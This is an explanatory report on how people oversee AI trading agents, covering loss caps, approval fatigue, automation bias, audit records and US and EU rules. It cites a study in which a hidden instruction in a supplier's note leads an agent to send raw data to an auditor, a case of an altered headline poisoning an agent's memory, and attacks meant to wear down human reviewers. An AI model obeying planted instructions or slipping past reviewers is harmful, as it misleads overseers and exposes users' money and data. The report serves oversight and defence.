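| Separately funded account | Losses larger than the deposit, in most cases | The loss of the whole deposit |
| Order limit | One huge mistaken order | Many small mistaken orders |
| Approval before each trade | Any order the customer recognises as wrong | Orders that look right, or that she approves without reading |
| Notification afterwards | A repeat of the same mistake | The trade that triggered the notification |
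| Disconnection | New orders | Losses on what the account already holds |
| Later review | The same fault next month | Any loss so far |

The broker's software enforces the separate account and the order limit, so they work even when nobody is paying attention. The other four depend on a person noticing that something is wrong.

Disconnecting an agent can also leave a plan half finished. If the agent has bought shares and was about to buy an option that protects against a fall, the customer keeps the shares without the protection.

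### When does a separate account cap the loss?

Suppose a customer with $40,000 in savings moves $2,000 into an agent account, and the agent can't trade with the rest. If the agent puts all $2,000 into one company and the company goes bankrupt, she loses 5% of her savings.

Borrowing can push her losses past this cap. If the agent borrows another $2,000 and buys $4,000 of the share, a 70% fall overnight leaves her with shares worth $1,200 and a debt of $2,000. She has lost her deposit and would still owe $800 after selling the shares. Brokers normally sell a borrower's shares before the debt exceeds their value, but they can't do this when the price drops that far between one trade and the next.

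Selling options can also lose more than the deposit. Suppose the agent sells an option to buy 100 shares at $55 each for $150, and the account doesn't own the shares. If a takeover bid lifts the price to $90, the account must buy the shares for $9,000 and sell them for $5,500. After the $150 is counted, the loss is $3,350, which is more than the deposit. Buying an option is safer, because the buyer can lose only what she paid for it. Brokers often restrict borrowing and the sale of options, so a customer should check what her agent account allows.

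A customer can also remove the cap herself by refilling the account after each loss. Five deposits of $2,000 put $10,000 at risk.

Roberts reports that Robinhood's customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. This can stop a single huge mistake like Lobstar Wilde's, but it does little to stop repeated small orders. An agent with a $200 limit that wrongly trades the full amount every minute of a 6.5-hour session places 390 orders worth $78,000 in total. If each trade costs 0.1%, the customer pays $78 in a day, or about 4% of a $2,000 account. A limit on the total traded per day would prevent this.

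### How wrong orders get through

Requiring a customer to approve each trade stops an agent from trading without her, but she can still approve wrong orders. Suppose the agent proposes 20 orders on each of 250 trading days, and 2% of them are wrong. That makes 100 wrong orders among the year's 5,000. If she catches 90% of them, she still approves 10, and if she catches half, she approves 50. At half a minute per order, she also spends about 42 hours a year checking.

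Expecting a human reviewer to catch half of a model's bad decisions may be realistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

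Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
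| The same facts, with the action's overall effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but even those with the clearest screen approved 24.2%. The drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the screen spelled out the effect.

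Trading agents can cause the same kind of problem. Suppose a customer with $2,000 in her agent account tells the agent to keep at most 30% in any one industry. The seventh $100 purchase of a chipmaker's shares breaks her rule, but it looks just like the first six on an approval screen.

If the customer with 5,000 orders a year performed like the reviewers who saw the full log, she would approve about 33 of the 100 wrong orders and refuse about 610 of the 4,900 good ones. Nine in ten of her refusals would be mistakes, which would give her a good reason to start approving every order.

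Her real rates could be better or worse. The volunteers were unpaid and had no money at stake, and people may check their own trades more carefully. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and someone who sees one bad order in fifty has less reason to stay alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem as approval fatigue, in which users who must repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention to them. Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

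Hossain and colleagues also built a program that tracks where the agent's files came from. It detected 89% of 120 rule-breaking actions. When it could block actions, one agent completed 5.0% of unsafe actions, down from 43.3%. But a program can check only precisely written rules, such as a 30% cap on one industry, and not an instruction to avoid "anything too risky".

### Automation bias

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they are not tired. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A trading app probably encourages the same bias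 if it lets a customer approve a trade with one tap but makes her open several screens to check it.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily stop people from following biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account. They followed it as readily as others followed a fair system, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

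The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because the professionals may have earned more by following the discriminatory system. They were paid more if the applicants they chose performed well, and in the researchers' loan data the discriminatory system was right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair system. Both systems were also much simpler than language models, and the fieldwork dates from 2023. The professionals sometimes overrode the fair system to suit their own prejudices, so letting people override a system can add mistakes as well as remove them.

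The funds experiment by Greubel and colleagues is closer to a saver's situation. It had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). Every participant made the final decision, yet most chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it.

Participants could have checked the advice with simple arithmetic, adding each provider's percentage fee to its fixed fee as a share of the payment. For someone investing 45 units per period, fees are 9% + 2/45, or 13.4%, at the better provider and 3% + 6/45, or 16.3%, at the worse one. But the chatbot was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would catch a mistake a chatbot made by itself.

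Showing people more of the agent's work may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues report that a new display helped them find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

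A human reviewer can make customers less careful. In the field experiment that HEC Paris reported, bank customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker was involved. Their extra trust makes sense only if the banker checks the recommendation before forwarding it.

### Nobody awake to approve

In a description quoted by Roberts, Robinhood says its agent can run an overnight strategy to "look for opportunities while you sleep". A sleeping customer can't approve trades, so the agent must either hold its orders until she wakes or place them without her approval.

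Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent sends the customer a request to buy a share at $50, and she sees it at 7 a.m., when the price is $54. If she approves it, she pays 8% more for a trade based on news that is five hours old. She could set a maximum price of $50.50, but then the order probably won't go through. If she has turned approval off, the agent buys at $50, but she won't see the notification until she wakes, and an agent that runs every minute can make 300 decisions in those five hours.

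She therefore depends overnight on the size of the account and the limits she set beforehand. She could lower those limits at night, or let the agent do research while she sleeps and propose trades in the morning.

### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade

After a loss, someone has to find the cause before they can fix it. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. On day 1, an altered headline says that Nvidia has received an upgrade, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. On day 9, a loss prompts a review. The reviewer has to trace the orders back to the headline, then look for every other trade that relied on the same belief.

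Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that would help.

| Record | What it would answer in the Nvidia case |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and stated confidence | What reason did the agent give for buying? |
| Inputs with times and sources | Which headline did it receive, and when? |
| Model version and settings | Which model and prompt produced each order? |
| Messages between agents | Did one agent pass the false belief to another? |
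| Results over time | How often were earlier trades at 90% confidence right? |
| Memory | When did the agent store the belief, and which orders used it? |
| Link from order to purpose | What was the order for, and did the rules allow it? |
| Human intervention | Who approved the order? |
| Outside records | How many shares does the broker show? |
| Replay with the same inputs | Would the agent buy again, with or without the headline? |

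The broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, but the agent's own record shows 3,000, because the broker could fill only 800 of the last 1,000 shares ordered. Without the broker's statement, the agent would keep making decisions as if the account held 200 more shares than it does.

Ren and colleagues say that reconstructing a single decision requires at least five of the ten items: the inputs, the reasoning, the model version, the link between the order and its purpose, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. These were research projects, so some firms may keep fuller records privately.

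When a customer connects an agent to her broker, the records are also scattered. The broker has the orders, the model's developer knows which version was running, and the customer's software may hold the instruction and the agent's memory. American brokers must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can change or keep a trail that lets them restore the originals. Ren and colleagues point out that this rule covers the broker's books, not an agent's internal notes.

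Even good records can be hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues cite Who&When, a benchmark that tests methods for diagnosing failures in teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the failures, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The benchmark did not involve trading, and newer methods may do better. A firm that knows which agent failed can switch it off, but the firm usually needs to know the step to prevent a repeat.

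Nobody can read every decision of an agent that trades around the clock. Ren and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary software keep the records, a language model sort through them and draft findings, and a person approve the findings. Every statement in the draft would have to cite a record. This would make the draft easier to check, but the person approving it could still trust it too readily because of automation bias.

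### FINRA's advice to firms, and what customers can do

American regulators have mostly offered suggestions about agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. FINRA's existing rules, such as those on supervision and record-keeping, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

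FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. Suggested safeguards for AI agents include keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who has authority to shut them down.

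Brokers such as Robinhood, meanwhile, let customers' agents trade. There is a reasonable case for treating these agents differently from a firm's own, because a firm's agent could reach thousands of accounts, while a customer's agent trades in one account that she chose to fund. But a firm has compliance staff and people who can test an agent, and most customers have neither. The case for different treatment is weaker for agents inside a broker's app, since a fault in the broker's tools could affect many customers at once.

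Banks have even less guidance on agents. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their advice on model risk, the danger of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as does *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. Banks should still choose suitable controls for these tools themselves, but the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on AI models, including agents.

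### Does the EU's oversight rule cover investment advice?

European rules put more duties on firms. Ren and colleagues report that, under a briefing ESMA issued in February 2026, an investment firm stays fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from others, and requirements on governance and explainability extend to AI. Since 2018, EU rules known as RTS 6 have required investment firms to test their trading algorithms, check orders before sending them, monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch that can cancel outstanding orders. These duties don't apply to a private customer who builds an agent at home.

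Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that the people who oversee such a system must be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

The financial uses on the Act's high-risk list are assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance. The list does not include investment advice or algorithmic trading. A chatbot that recommends funds therefore normally falls outside Article 14, although a system that decides whether a customer may borrow to invest could fall within it.

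Article 14 might also do less about automation bias than it appears to. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only the company that provides a system has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. The organisation that uses the system controls other causes of the bias, such as how it organises and motivates its reviewers.

### Approval in name only

Asking a customer for approval 20 times a day can leave her worse off than not asking at all. If she just taps through the prompts, she may stop few mistakes, but each tap records that she agreed, which could help the broker in a dispute.

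SR 26-2 doesn't apply to agents, but its standard of "effective challenge" is useful. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to change the outcome. A customer can always refuse a trade, but she may lack the expertise or information to know when she should. An employee who reviews an agent's work may have the expertise but worry that too many refusals will hurt her career.

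*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to make approval more meaningful. Reviewers can decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, and give a reason whether or not they agree with it. Their employer can keep the workload manageable and check a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. A saver could similarly write down how much she wants in shares before the agent proposes a portfolio. This takes time, so it suits an agent that rebalances a pension twice a year much better than one that trades 20 times a day.

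For frequent trading, the customer could approve the strategy and any unusually large orders, and let a program enforce limits on the rest. If 50 of the year's 5,000 orders need her approval, spending ten minutes on each would take about 8 hours, compared with 42 hours for a quick look at all 5,000. But if large orders are no more likely to be wrong than small ones, about 99 of the 100 wrong orders would go through without her review. This arrangement therefore makes sense only if the limits keep the cost of each mistake small.

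According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned which actions need attention, but the data don't show that they interrupt at the right moments. More intervention is not always better, since among users of one AI investment adviser, those who intervened more had worse results.

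A company can easily show that it has a stop button and has trained its staff. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* contrasts checklists of such items with studies that measure whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly. A broker could run a similar test by planting mistakes in a practice account, such as an order for 100 shares when the customer asked for 10, and counting how many customers approve them.
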